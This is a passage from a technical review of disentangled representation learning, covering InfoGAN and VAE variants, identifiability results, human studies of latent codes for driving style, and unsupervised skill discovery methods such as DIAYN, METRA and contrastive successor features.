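Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary InfoGAN for 25 epochs, then replaced its factored Q with one that could represent correlations. The FactorVAE score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible value for five codes, and training soon broke down. Because the new version was unstable, the experiment does not show how much a factored Q helps to separate factors.

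The evidence is cleaner for variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders usually predict a separate normal distribution, with a learned width, for each latent dimension. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced this with a more flexible distribution and changed nothing else in the model or training procedure. The average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites, a data set of simple white shapes, and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, which contains coloured objects in a room. The factored encoder apparently supplied much of the inductive bias. This is only indirect evidence about InfoGAN's Q, because a VAE has a different objective.

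### A study of more than 12,000 autoencoders

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well six existing methods worked in practice, using seven data sets and six strengths of each method's special training term. They trained every combination from 50 random starting points, or seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and a ten-dimensional code.

The study tested only variants of the VAE, so it provides no measurements of InfoGAN. The simplest, β-VAE, gives extra weight to the term that keeps the encoder's output close to the prior. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the dimensions of the code. The other three either gradually relax the limit on how much information the code can carry or push the code's covariance towards that of independent variables.

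Locatello and colleagues scored the models with six metrics, including the FactorVAE score and the MIG. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often beat one with a bad seed and a good setting, and no method was consistently best. One good run of a new method is therefore weak evidence of how well the next run will do.

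The methods did not even reliably make the dimensions of the code independent. An encoder outputs a distribution for each image, and the penalties generally reduced the dependence between dimensions when codes were sampled from these distributions. But researchers normally use the mean of each distribution as the code, and for most methods a stronger penalty made the dimensions of the mean more dependent.

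Five of the six metrics tended to agree on which models were better, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other data sets. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each dimension depends on at most one factor. Metrics that agree on average can still differ widely on individual models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compares two models whose latent traversals look about equally disentangled. The first has a higher MIG than the second (0.66 against 0.33) but a lower DCI Disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94). DCI Disentanglement measures whether each dimension captures only one factor, while the MIG measures whether only one dimension captures each factor.

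Because runs vary so much, users need a way to pick out the good ones. Locatello and colleagues first tried quantities that require no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the value of the training objective, but none correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores.

They then used labels on one data set to choose settings for another. They compared the chosen setting with a randomly selected model and counted how often it did at least as well:

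| Test of the chosen setting | At least as good as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same metric, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different metric | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same metric | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different metric | 54.9% |

A coin toss would give about 50%. Even when a good setting carried over, this procedure gave no way to tell a good seed from a bad one on the new data.

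Researchers had also hoped that disentangled codes would make later tasks easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's code. Predictions tended to be more accurate for models with higher disentanglement scores on dSprites and its variants, but the relationship was weaker or absent on some other data sets. To measure whether the classifiers needed fewer examples, the team divided their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement did not reliably improve this ratio.

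This is limited evidence that disentanglement isn't useful, because few of the models were well disentangled and predicting the factors is only one possible task. In their later commentary, Locatello and colleagues cite work in which disentanglement helped with fairness and with abstract visual reasoning.

### InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality

Early comparisons suggested that InfoGAN separated factors much less well than VAE variants did. Lin and colleagues examined this on dSprites, whose images differ in shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Their results, along with the earlier published figures for InfoGAN, are:

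| Method | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, earlier results | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, retuned | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| FactorVAE, with a penalty weight of 10 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| InfoGAN-CR, selected by ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Lin and colleagues made the retuned version by applying newer techniques for stabilising GANs, including different learning rates for the generator and the discriminator, to the implementation behind the poor FactorVAE score. It has no new term for separating factors. The retuning accounts for 0.23 of the total improvement of 0.33 in the FactorVAE score, but for less than half of the improvement in the MIG. Comparing only 0.59 with 0.92 would therefore overstate the new method's contribution.

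InfoGAN-CR adds a contrastive regulariser, a training term based on pairs of images. The program makes two images that share the value of one randomly chosen code and draws the other codes separately for each image. Another network predicts which code the two images share. The generator and this network both train to make the prediction correct, which encourages each code to have a distinct visible effect. At first, the unshared codes differ by at least 1.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes the task easy. The program removes this minimum later in training.

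InfoGAN-CR trains without labels, so the theorem still applies. A network that can recover the original codes from two images can also calculate the mixed codes and identify which of those the images share, so in principle mixed codes would do equally well on the new task. The term still helped in practice, which suggests that changes in a single factor were easier for the networks to learn than changes in a mixture.

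Lin and colleagues had used the true factors to tune InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR. To remove this need, they developed ModelCentrality, which compares trained models with each other:

1. Train many models with different settings.
2. Generate images with one model and treat its codes as the true factors.
3. Encode these images with a second model and calculate the second model's FactorVAE score.
4. Exchange the roles of the two models and average the two scores.
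5. Repeat for all pairs, and choose the model with the highest average similarity to the others.

The method assumes that well-disentangled models resemble each other, while poorly disentangled ones mix the factors in different ways. Lin and colleagues found that, among 76 InfoGAN-CR models, those with the best scores on the true factors were the most similar to each other. On a second data set, of rendered teapots, the selected models reached a FactorVAE score of 1.00 and a MIG of 0.53. Part of the apparent gain comes from selecting individual models, since the InfoGAN-CR scores of 0.88 and 0.37 on dSprites are averages over 50 runs.

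Models can agree and still be wrong. If most runs of a driving model combined low speed with long distance in a single "caution" code, ModelCentrality would probably select one of those runs. Lin and colleagues also made a version of dSprites in which position is naturally described by an angle and a distance from the centre (polar coordinates). None of the leading methods they tried recovered these coordinates.

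### What can make factors identifiable

Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling. The most direct way to make factors identifiable is to add a few labels. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. But someone has to name the factors before labelling them, so labels are less useful for discovering a factor that nobody has thought of.

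Paired examples can help single out the right factors without labels for them. Drivers A and B in the earlier table differ only in speed, which changes one of the original codes but two of the mixed codes. If a researcher knows that each pair differs in a single factor, a model that changes as few codes as possible will favour the original ones. Lin and colleagues suggest using pairs such as photographs of the same person with and without glasses. Locatello's dissertation proves that the factors are identifiable under a form of weak supervision in which nobody observes them.

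Changes over time can provide similar information. Suppose that speed at one moment has a correlation of 0.9 with speed a second later, that the corresponding figure for distance is 0.5, and that speed and distance vary independently. For normally distributed factors, a 45-degree rotation gives two codes that are independent at any single moment. But new code 1 now has a correlation of

½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2

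with new code 2 one second later. The original codes have no such correlation, so a method that looks for codes independent at every time lag can reject the mixture. If speed and distance changed at the same rate, the correlation would be zero and the ambiguity would remain. Locatello and colleagues pointed to general results of this kind for time series, which Hyvärinen and Morioka published in 2016.

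This is promising for behavioural data, which are recorded over time. However, InfoGAIL does not use time in this way, and its code stays fixed for a whole rollout. Time is also less helpful for identifying lasting styles, because a driver's preferred speed and distance may both stay constant throughout every recording. Related questions about identifiability arise for skills that agents learn through exploration.

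Other work relies on assumptions about how factors affect the data. Simon and colleagues proved that factors are identifiable if they meet two main conditions, along with some technical ones. The first is that different factors change the output in directions at right angles to each other. If x = f(z) is the output, this means

(∂f/∂z_i)ᵀ(∂f/∂z_j) = 0 for all i ≠ j.

In the example with two uniform codes, suppose the output is the pair of numbers for speed and distance. Changing the original codes one at a time then moves the output in directions at right angles to each other, which almost never happens with the mixed codes.

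The second condition is that every combination of factor values can occur. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by polar coordinates. Both sets of coordinates act at right angles. On a rectangular field, the ball can have any combination of horizontal and vertical positions, but it can reach the greatest distances from the centre only towards the corners, so the condition favours horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a circular field, these coordinates fail the condition because the ball cannot be at the far right and the far top at once.

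These conditions allow factors to be correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible. Simon and colleagues tested the theory by training 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the right-angle constraint fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Models with the constraint often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were correlated.

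Simon and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But the two conditions are themselves an inductive bias, which is what the theorem requires, and they may not hold for factors people care about. For example, in the formula for the artificial drivers on the oval track, a higher speed and a longer time gap both increase the desired distance to the car ahead, so their effects overlap.

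*From Core to Detail* (2026) also uses orthogonality to rule out rotated codes, but only as a soft constraint, because enforcing it strictly can make the generated data less accurate.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of representations in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training gives the same result, apart from simple changes such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if that result also matches the factors that generated the data. ModelCentrality measures agreement between training runs, so it provides direct evidence only of statistical identifiability.

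Nelson and colleagues proved that an ordinary autoencoder can come close to recovering the true factors under strong assumptions. The factors must be independent and not normally distributed, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct the data perfectly. The construction in the impossibility theorem depends on stretching the codes before and after rotating them. A process that nearly preserves distances leaves little room for stretching, so the main remaining ambiguity is a rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then undo the rotation by finding directions that are as independent as possible. This works for two uniform factors, for example, because their values fill a square, and tilting the square makes its coordinates dependent.

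They tested the approach on four image data sets. ICA raised the autoencoder's average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. However, they used labels to select the models for this comparison, so it shows the best the method can achieve rather than what a user without labels should expect.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) studies what can still be recovered when the usual assumptions fail. Its theory compares two groups of observed variables and distinguishes the latent factors that influence both groups from those that influence only one. Given separate records of steering and braking, for example, the aim would be to separate the factors that affect both from those that affect only one, even if the individual factors within each set remained mixed.

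## What people can and cannot learn by looking at a factor

The conditions that make factors identifiable are hard to check on real recordings, so most researchers still interpret a code by looking at latent traversals. How much they can learn this way depends on who chose the examples and on whether the name given to the code still fits examples that the person who named it had not seen.

### What inspection offers

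Inspecting a factor requires no labels, whereas scores such as the MIG require the true factors, which nobody has for human drivers. Inspection can also reveal a factor that nobody thought to record, as InfoGAN's traversals did with face width. And if a code is meant to let people understand or steer a model, the natural way to test it is to have people try.

Human perception may also supply some of the inductive bias that the training objectives lack. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) rotated a representation in which one dimension controlled wall colour and another controlled floor colour. As with the rotated codes for speed and distance, a test of independence cannot detect the change, but a person can see it at once because each dimension now alters both colours.

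Zhu and colleagues measured this without a person. They moved along each dimension in small steps and used an image-recognition network to add up the visual differences between successive images. The total was lowest when the dimensions matched the two colours. They used this total to score trained models and tested the score on 1,800 of the autoencoders from the study by Locatello and colleagues. Its rank correlation with the MIG was 0.49, where 1 would mean the same ranking. A model could also score well by leaving out some of the factors, so the correlation was higher, at 0.66, among models that used more than four dimensions.

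People can see that a factor mixes several properties only if the combination looks unnatural. Two colours changing together look odd, but speed and distance changing together can look like a single property, caution. Even colours can have several natural descriptions. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a model without labels has no information about whether someone wants red, green and blue or hue, saturation and brightness.

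### How a convincing traversal can mislead

Published traversals are usually selected from a larger set. Suppose that a meaningless code has a 5% chance of producing a short row of outputs that looks interpretable. A researcher who trains five models with ten such codes each then has a 92% chance of finding at least one such row. Chen and colleagues disclosed how they chose their rows for faces and chairs, but when a paper doesn't disclose this, readers can't tell how many codes the researchers passed over.

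People name a factor only after the model has learned it, and different people may choose different names. When Ross and colleagues tested interactive reconstruction on handwritten digits, participants labelled one dimension of a β-TCVAE "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". If only one person had looked, any of these could have become the caption. Someone who can't name a dimension may still understand something about it. One participant felt able to tell what certain dimensions were doing but had no agreed word for it.

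Several factors that tend to occur together can look like a single factor. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) learned a code of three numbers for each driver in a simulator, using InfoGAN's bound as one of the training terms. They also trained one direction in the code space to predict the driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. Among new drivers, position along this direction correlated with average speed (0.49), the number of lane changes (0.47) and the time gap to the car ahead when changing lanes (−0.46). "Aggression" is a reasonable name for this combination, but someone who watched a few clips might equally well have called it "speed". If all three behaviours change together in the clips, watching them can't show which name is right.

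A traversal from one starting point may not show what a factor does from another. The clearest evidence comes from *Playable Video Generation* (2021), in which Menapace, Lathuilière and colleagues trained models on unlabelled tennis videos so that a user could steer the player by choosing a code value at each step. To learn what the values meant, they generated one clip per value from each of 23 starting frames, using the same value at every step. People then said whether the player moved left, right, forward or backward, hit the ball, stayed in place, or did something else.

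Menapace and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their own method scored 0.469. MoCoGAN, an earlier method that they adapted to the task and that learns its codes with an InfoGAN loss, scored −0.003. Yet people answered "other" for only 1.8% of MoCoGAN's clips, about as often as for the better method. They could recognise an action in nearly every clip, but the same code value produced different actions from different starting frames. Someone who saw MoCoGAN's clips from only one starting frame could therefore have named every code value without noticing this inconsistency.

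The better method also has a mutual information term, so the comparison doesn't count against mutual information itself. Menapace and colleagues also checked the codes against the player's measured movement. The codes explained about 28% of the variance in that movement for their method and none for MoCoGAN.

Finally, looking at dimensions one at a time hides how they interact. Ross and colleagues made a data set called Sinelines, in which every curve is a straight line plus a wave:

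x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The frequency of the wave is z₄ and its height is z₃. When the height is close to zero, changing the frequency has almost no visible effect, so a traversal that starts there would suggest that z₄ does nothing. Similarly, changing a code for following distance would have no visible effect on an empty road.

### Interactive reconstruction

Ross and colleagues wanted a task that people could do well only if they understood the dimensions together. Participants try to match a target output using one control per dimension, usually a slider, while the screen shows how closely their output agrees with the target. Each question ends when agreement reaches 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits. Participants may move on without a match after 30 seconds, or 45 for digits.

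They compared this with a task closer to how people read traversals. Participants saw one output and judged whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. To help them, they also saw either traversals of that dimension or groups of examples with low, medium and high values.

Ross and colleagues knew the true factors for dSprites and Sinelines, so they could build a model whose dimensions matched them exactly. They compared it with a VAE and a plain autoencoder, which has no term that keeps its codes close to a prior. No such exact model exists for MNIST digits, so there they compared five learned models, including InfoGAN and a β-TCVAE that received the digit labels during training.

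Ninety people recruited online worked on the synthetic data, 15 for each combination of task and data set, and each of them tried all three models. Another 105 worked on digits, with 15 for each of seven models. Ross and colleagues also asked 13 students to think aloud while they worked. The table gives the online results for interactive reconstruction with five-dimensional codes:

| Data | Model | DCI Disentanglement | MIG | Questions completed | Difficulty (1–7) |
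|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | autoencoder | – | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | – | – | 40% | 5.9 |
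| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | – | 73% | 3.4 |

InfoGAN's 13-point lead over the autoencoder is unremarkable given a standard error of about 10 points, with 15 people per model, and people found the two models about equally hard. The comparison is slightly uneven, because InfoGAN's targets came from its prior while the other models' targets came from real digits. Still, these figures give little reason to think that ordinary users find all of InfoGAN's dimensions clear.

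Scores on the simpler task were a poor measure of how well people understood the factors. On Sinelines, people who saw groups of examples answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the model with the true factors. The autoencoder's high and low examples were so uniform that participants could match them by eye. One participant described this strategy as "blind trust" in visual matching. For the true factors, some questions were nearly impossible because a wave shifted by a full cycle looks the same as an unshifted one.

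Even the layout of a traversal affected people's judgements. They struggled to judge a shape's horizontal position when both the row and the shape's movement ran from left to right, but they judged vertical position almost perfectly.

Participants can also complete some reconstructions without understanding the model, by moving one slider at a time until the agreement stops rising. Several students did this with the autoencoder, and one said it left them enough attention to hold a conversation. People did better with the labelled β-TCVAE than with the unlabelled one. Ross and colleagues considered whether the labelled model only seemed easier to understand because it produced a narrower range of outputs, which would leave less to search. They found that this explanation didn't fit, because the labelled model reproduced digits more accurately, which suggests a wider range.

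The numbers probably overstate how well the worst models did, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who failed all seven digit questions. With a ten-dimensional autoencoder, they kept only 42% of participants, who completed 35% of the questions. With a ten-dimensional version of the labelled model, they kept 88%, who completed 71%.

For one dimension of the labelled model, five students working separately wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw", which all describe much the same thing. On average, only a fifth of the students could name a given dimension of the autoencoder. The students did not label InfoGAN's dimensions, so there are no independent names for them.

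Human performance roughly followed the disentanglement scores. On both synthetic data sets, the autoencoder came last and the true factors came first by both measures, but three models per data set is a weak test. However, people rated the VAE for dSprites much harder than the one for Sinelines, even though both had a DCI score of 0.40. The dSprites VAE had two dimensions that moved the shape diagonally, which one participant found confusing, while the Sinelines VAE had separate dimensions for the slope and height of the line. No scores exist for the digits, but people did better with the β-TCVAE than with the plain VAE, as one would expect from the β-TCVAE's results on synthetic data.

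None of this involved behaviour. Participants saw each output whole and could redraw it instantly, and the program could measure its distance from the target. Even so, eight of the ten students who worked on digits complained that the agreement figure sometimes did not match what looked similar to them. This problem would be worse for driving, because two cautious drives on different roads have hardly any positions in common, and a policy that samples its actions can produce two different drives from the same code.

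### Why behaviour is harder to judge

A single image is enough to show a digit's slant, but a lasting trait can be seen only over time. Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make this point about racing drivers in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*, because lap times depend on fatigue and that day's risk-taking as well as on skill. They therefore learned one code per driver from several laps. One training term rewards mutual information, as in InfoGAN, and others tie parts of the code to measured subskills such as vehicle handling and gaze control.

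A professional coach independently rated 22 drivers who were not in the model's training data. The coach's ratings and the model's estimates of overall skill had a rank correlation of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.94. This is unusually good evidence that a code agrees with expert judgement, but it covers only overall skill, and a coach might not recognise the separate subskills. The coach also worked with these drivers throughout a coaching study, while readers of a paper might see ten seconds of video.

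Apparent differences in driving style may also come from the scene. A long gap to the car ahead can reflect a cautious driver or fast traffic. *StyleDrive* (2025) therefore compares aggressive and conservative driving in similar places with no pedestrians and no car ahead. *PersonaDrive* (2026), a study of simulated driving, had 15 people drive their routes three times, under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions, in random order so that growing familiarity with the route would not look like a change of style. Average speed was 9.8 miles per hour under conservative instructions, 13.2 under neutral and 17.5 under aggressive. Differences that people act out on request are probably easier to see than differences between their ordinary ways of driving.

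Matching the scenes has a drawback, because a factor may mean different things in different scenes. In the MAVERIC study, the minimum distance to the car ahead was not significantly related to aggression, although other researchers often treat it as a sign of aggression. Schrum and colleagues suggest this is because their drivers were on a two-lane road with light traffic and could overtake whenever they liked. A driver who cannot overtake has to express impatience in some other way.

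Skills are even harder to interpret when they depend on another agent's behaviour. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI agent learns skills that respond to what its human partner is doing, so a viewer who watches only the agent misses part of what defines each skill. With 19 human partners, the method earned 22–47% more joint reward than an earlier one. This shows that the skills were useful to the partners, but not that the partners could say what the skills were.

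Some factors affect behaviour only in rare situations. Suppose a code changes only how hard a car brakes in an emergency, and one clip in 200 contains an emergency. Someone who watches 20 randomly chosen clips has less than a 10% chance of seeing the code have any effect.

### Studies in which people judged driving

MAVERIC again provides the most direct test of a learned driving code. Twenty-four people drove in the simulator so that the model could infer their codes. They then rode in cars that used their own code, a more aggressive version, a more cautious version, and a version shifted at right angles to the aggression direction. They rated the aggressive version more aggressive than the car that copied their own style, and the cautious version less aggressive. They rated the fourth car about as aggressive as themselves, even though the shift in its code changed its minimum distance to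 other cars.

The sideways shift makes this experiment convincing. Without it, the result might only have meant that people perceive any unfamiliar driving as more aggressive. But the factor's name came from the questionnaire used in training, and the researchers asked about aggressiveness directly, so the experiment confirms a name they had already chosen. It can't show what passengers would have called the difference themselves.

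Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose among more categories in *PersonaDrive*, a separate project from the simulator study of the same name. They defined nine driving personas by combining three levels of urgency with three levels of comfort. For each persona, a language model set the parameters of a path and wrote a matching request from a passenger. Thirteen participants saw shuffled pairs of path and text and had to identify the persona. They were right 85.7% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

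This is weak evidence of how recognisable the driving was, because the text alone could reveal the answer. A passenger described as rushing to save a friend is clearly in a hurry, whatever the path looks like. Lee and colleagues report lower accuracy near the middle of the grid, but the lowest figure, 67.4%, was for the least urgent and most comfortable persona, which is at a corner of the grid. Showing the paths without the text would have been a better test.

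Asking drivers about themselves is not a reliable substitute. Most participants in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) believed they adapted their driving to traffic. According to the MAVERIC paper, that study's main finding was that people prefer cars that drive the way they think they drive, which often differs from how they actually drive. *Shareable Driving Style Learning and Analysis with a Hierarchical Latent Model* (2023) combined a questionnaire with scores from an expert in the passenger seat, so it did not rely only on drivers' views of themselves.

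*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), which names the dimensions of models that link images and text, evaluated its names by showing 23 people images with two lists of concepts and asking which list they preferred. The participants did not know which method had produced each list, so they could not favour a particular method. However, people may prefer a plausible name to an accurate one.

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) replaces human inspection with an automatic procedure, arguing that assigning meanings to dimensions by hand is slow and can make a model perform worse. One version of the procedure swaps parts of the code between two examples and uses a trained classifier to identify which factor changed. For one model, this raised a score for swapping factors from 0.69 to 0.70 and a score for generating them from 0.67 to 0.71. However, the procedure requires labels, so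 it can only find factors that someone has already listed.

### A test for a driving code

A stricter test is to ask whether a name helps someone else predict what the code will do. For a policy whose code has two values, it could run as follows:

1. Train the model from ten random seeds and keep all ten.
2. Pick starting scenes at random, with varied roads and traffic, and divide them into a naming set and a test set. Run the policy from every scene under both code values.
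3. Show the naming clips, grouped by code value, to a few people working separately. Each writes down what distinguishes the groups, for example "the car in group A stays farther back".
4. Give each description to people who have not seen those clips. Show them pairs of test clips, each pair from one scene and in random order, and ask which clip belongs to group A.
5. Repeat the naming and the prediction with a shuffled code, which means assigning the clips to groups at random. Don't tell anyone which groups are real.
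6. Do this for every seed and report all the results.

Guessing is right 50% of the time on average. With one judgement on each of 40 pairs, guessing would produce 27 or more correct answers about 2% of the time. If ten people judge the same 40 pairs, their 400 judgements are not independent, because they all see the same scenes.

The shuffled code shows how easily people see a pattern in random groups. Two small groups of clips always differ in some way, so people will probably find a name for these groups too, but that name should not help them predict the code for new clips. If their predictions for the shuffled code are also well above 50%, something other than the driving, such as the order of the clips, is revealing the answer.

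The test set should include cases where factors that usually occur together do not, such as a fast car that keeps a long distance, so that people can tell the factors apart. Human recordings may contain such cases even if the policy never drives that way, and the inference network can assign them to a code value. Using recordings also guards against a code that produces a difference absent from the demonstrations, like the two routes that the robot arm of Hausman and colleagues took to a single target.

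People can also try a description written for one model on clips from a model trained with a different seed, after checking whether the two code values have swapped. If each description works for its own model but not for the others, the descriptions are accurate, but the models have found different factors in the same data.

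## Codes learned from exploration and from raw video (2016–2026)

InfoGAIL and its successors learn from recordings that include the expert's actions. Two other lines of research apply the same principle without such recordings. In skill discovery, an agent without rewards or examples learns behaviours from which an observer could guess its code. In latent action learning, a model compresses the change from one frame of ordinary video to the next into a code.

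Methods that learn without demonstrations also lose a safeguard. InfoGAIL's discriminator penalises behaviour that the expert never showed, which limits the differences a code can represent. An exploring agent has no such limit, so its codes can represent any recognisable difference between its behaviours. A video model imitates its data, but its code can capture anything that moves in the picture.

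### Skills from which the code can be guessed

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) in 2016. VIC gives the agent a code z, usually called a skill in this field, and rewards it when the final state reveals which skill it was using. For a starting state s₀ and a final state s_T, it maximises I(z; s_T | s₀). Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewards the agent in every state along the way. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, write DIAYN's objective as

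I(s; z) + H(a|s, z).

The entropy term H(a|s, z) encourages the agent to act as randomly as it can while its skill stays recognisable. InfoGAN's variational bound turns the mutual information into a reward for each state:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q is the inference network and p(z) is the fixed probability of drawing each skill.

Suppose that an agent on an open field has four equally likely skills, so −log p(z) is 1.39. One round of training could then go as follows:

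1. The program draws skill 2 and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. In earlier episodes, skill 2 happened to end up on the left slightly more often than the others. The inference network therefore gives it a probability of 0.4 on the left and 0.1 on the right.
3. A state on the left earns log 0.4 + 1.39 = 0.47, and a state on the right earns log 0.1 + 1.39 = −0.92.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the agent go left more often under skill 2.
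5. The inference network trains on the new states and becomes more confident. If its probability for skill 2 on the left rises to 0.9, the reward there rises to 1.28.

An accident early in training decided that skill 2 would mean "left".

The reward cannot exceed 1.39, and this causes DIAYN's best-known failure. Four skills that take the agent to the four corners of the field can earn the maximum. If the inference network can distinguish positions 10 centimetres apart, four skills that barely leave the starting point can earn it too, and they are easier to learn. Rho and colleagues point out that minor differences are enough to maximise the objective as long as the network can detect them. A robot with many joints can produce such differences in even more ways, such as by holding its wrist at four slightly different angles.

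### METRA and contrastive successor features

METRA, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, rewards the agent for going far. It learns a representation φ(s), a short list of numbers for each state, and its skills are directions in the space of those numbers. When a step takes the agent from s to s′, the reward is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz,

where z is a vector of length one. The reward is high when the step moves the representation in the direction of the skill. METRA also requires that no single step change the representation by more than one unit. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz. An agent that twitches on the spot therefore earns almost nothing, while one that keeps moving in the right direction for 50 steps can earn up to 50.

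Park and colleagues derived METRA from another measure of dependence and presented it as an alternative to mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, examined whether mutual information skill learning (MISL) could explain METRA's success after all. They showed that METRA's training of φ approximately maximises

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz] − E[log E_{z′} exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)],

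which is a lower bound on I(s, s′; z). The alignment term, before the minus sign, is high when each step points in the direction of the skill that produced it. The contrast term, after the minus sign, subtracts the score that the same step would get with randomly drawn skills z′. METRA has no contrast term, but its limit on step length has roughly the same effect. Zheng and colleagues also found that METRA's algorithm enforces this limit only on average. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the average squared step length was 0.988 after training, but individual steps varied.

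The explanation is less complete for the policy, because METRA's reward contains only the alignment term. For a two-dimensional skill and a step that points exactly in its direction, doubling the step's length from one unit to two raises the alignment term from 1 to 2. With the contrast term included, the reward rises only from 0.76 to 1.18, so the agent gains less from large changes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that mutual information can still produce good skills, but when they rewarded the policy with the full bound, including the contrast term, the ant failed to discover skills.

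Their method, contrastive successor features (CSF), changes METRA in two ways. It trains φ directly on the bound above, which removes the need to enforce a limit on step length. It also predicts the total future change in φ, which is a vector, and multiplies it by z to estimate the total future reward, which most methods predict as a single number.

On six simulated control tasks, CSF performed about as well as METRA. It depended heavily on multiplying the change in φ by z, and its performance collapsed when Zheng and colleagues replaced this product with a general network or a distance measure. They measured exploration by counting the distinct positions the agent reached, so the comparison measures how widely the skills spread but not whether a person would recognise them.

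Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied the same idea to the answers of language models. They put a strategy number in the prompt and rewarded answers both for being correct and for being more probable with that number than on average across all the numbers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct rose by about 3% for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with no loss on single attempts, but fell for a third, smaller model. The reward is calculated from the probabilities of individual words or parts of words, so different phrasings of the same solution could also raise it.

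### What diverse skills can identify

Skill discovery also produces the representation φ, and under certain assumptions this representation recovers the true state of the environment. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for CSF. In their setting, the agent receives an observation o, such as a camera image, that depends on a hidden state s, such as the robot's position and joint angles. Their main assumptions are:

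- The skills point in enough different directions to span the state space.
- Every change in the true state, s′ − s, has length one. Under skill z these changes cluster around z, with a density proportional to exp(κ zᵀ(s′ − s)), where κ sets how tightly they cluster.
- Over all skills together, every direction of change is equally common.
- The skills are diverse, meaning that an ideal observer could tell from two consecutive states which skill the agent was using.
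- Two different states never produce the same observation.
- The network multiplies the change in φ by z, as in CSF, and training finds the best possible solution.

Under these assumptions, φ(o) = As for some fixed matrix A, so the features are identifiable up to a linear transformation. This excludes the curved distortions that the general impossibility theorem allows, but not rotations, so a single feature may still mix factors such as speed and distance. A researcher who knew the true state in a few cases could work out A and undo the mixing. The result does not establish what any particular skill means.

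The assumptions about how states change are strict. A robot's joint angles and velocities are unlikely to change by the same total amount at every step, or equally often in every direction. Reizinger and colleagues defend these assumptions with plots by Zheng and colleagues, but those plots show changes in a learned two-dimensional representation rather than in the true state.

Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained CSF on a simulated cheetah, ant and quadruped, with as many features as true state variables, and then fitted a linear map between the two. The fit was strong when the agent observed the state itself, but this is a fairly easy test because the encoder could have copied its input, although nothing in the objective required it to. When the quadruped had only camera images, the fit was still good for the features but only moderate for their changes from step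 to step.

When the ant experiments reduced diversity by using only a small, fixed set of skills, the ant explored less and the linear fit was worse, as the theory predicts. When φ had fewer dimensions than the state, a linear map could no longer recover the state, but the agent could still use its skills to do well on later tasks.

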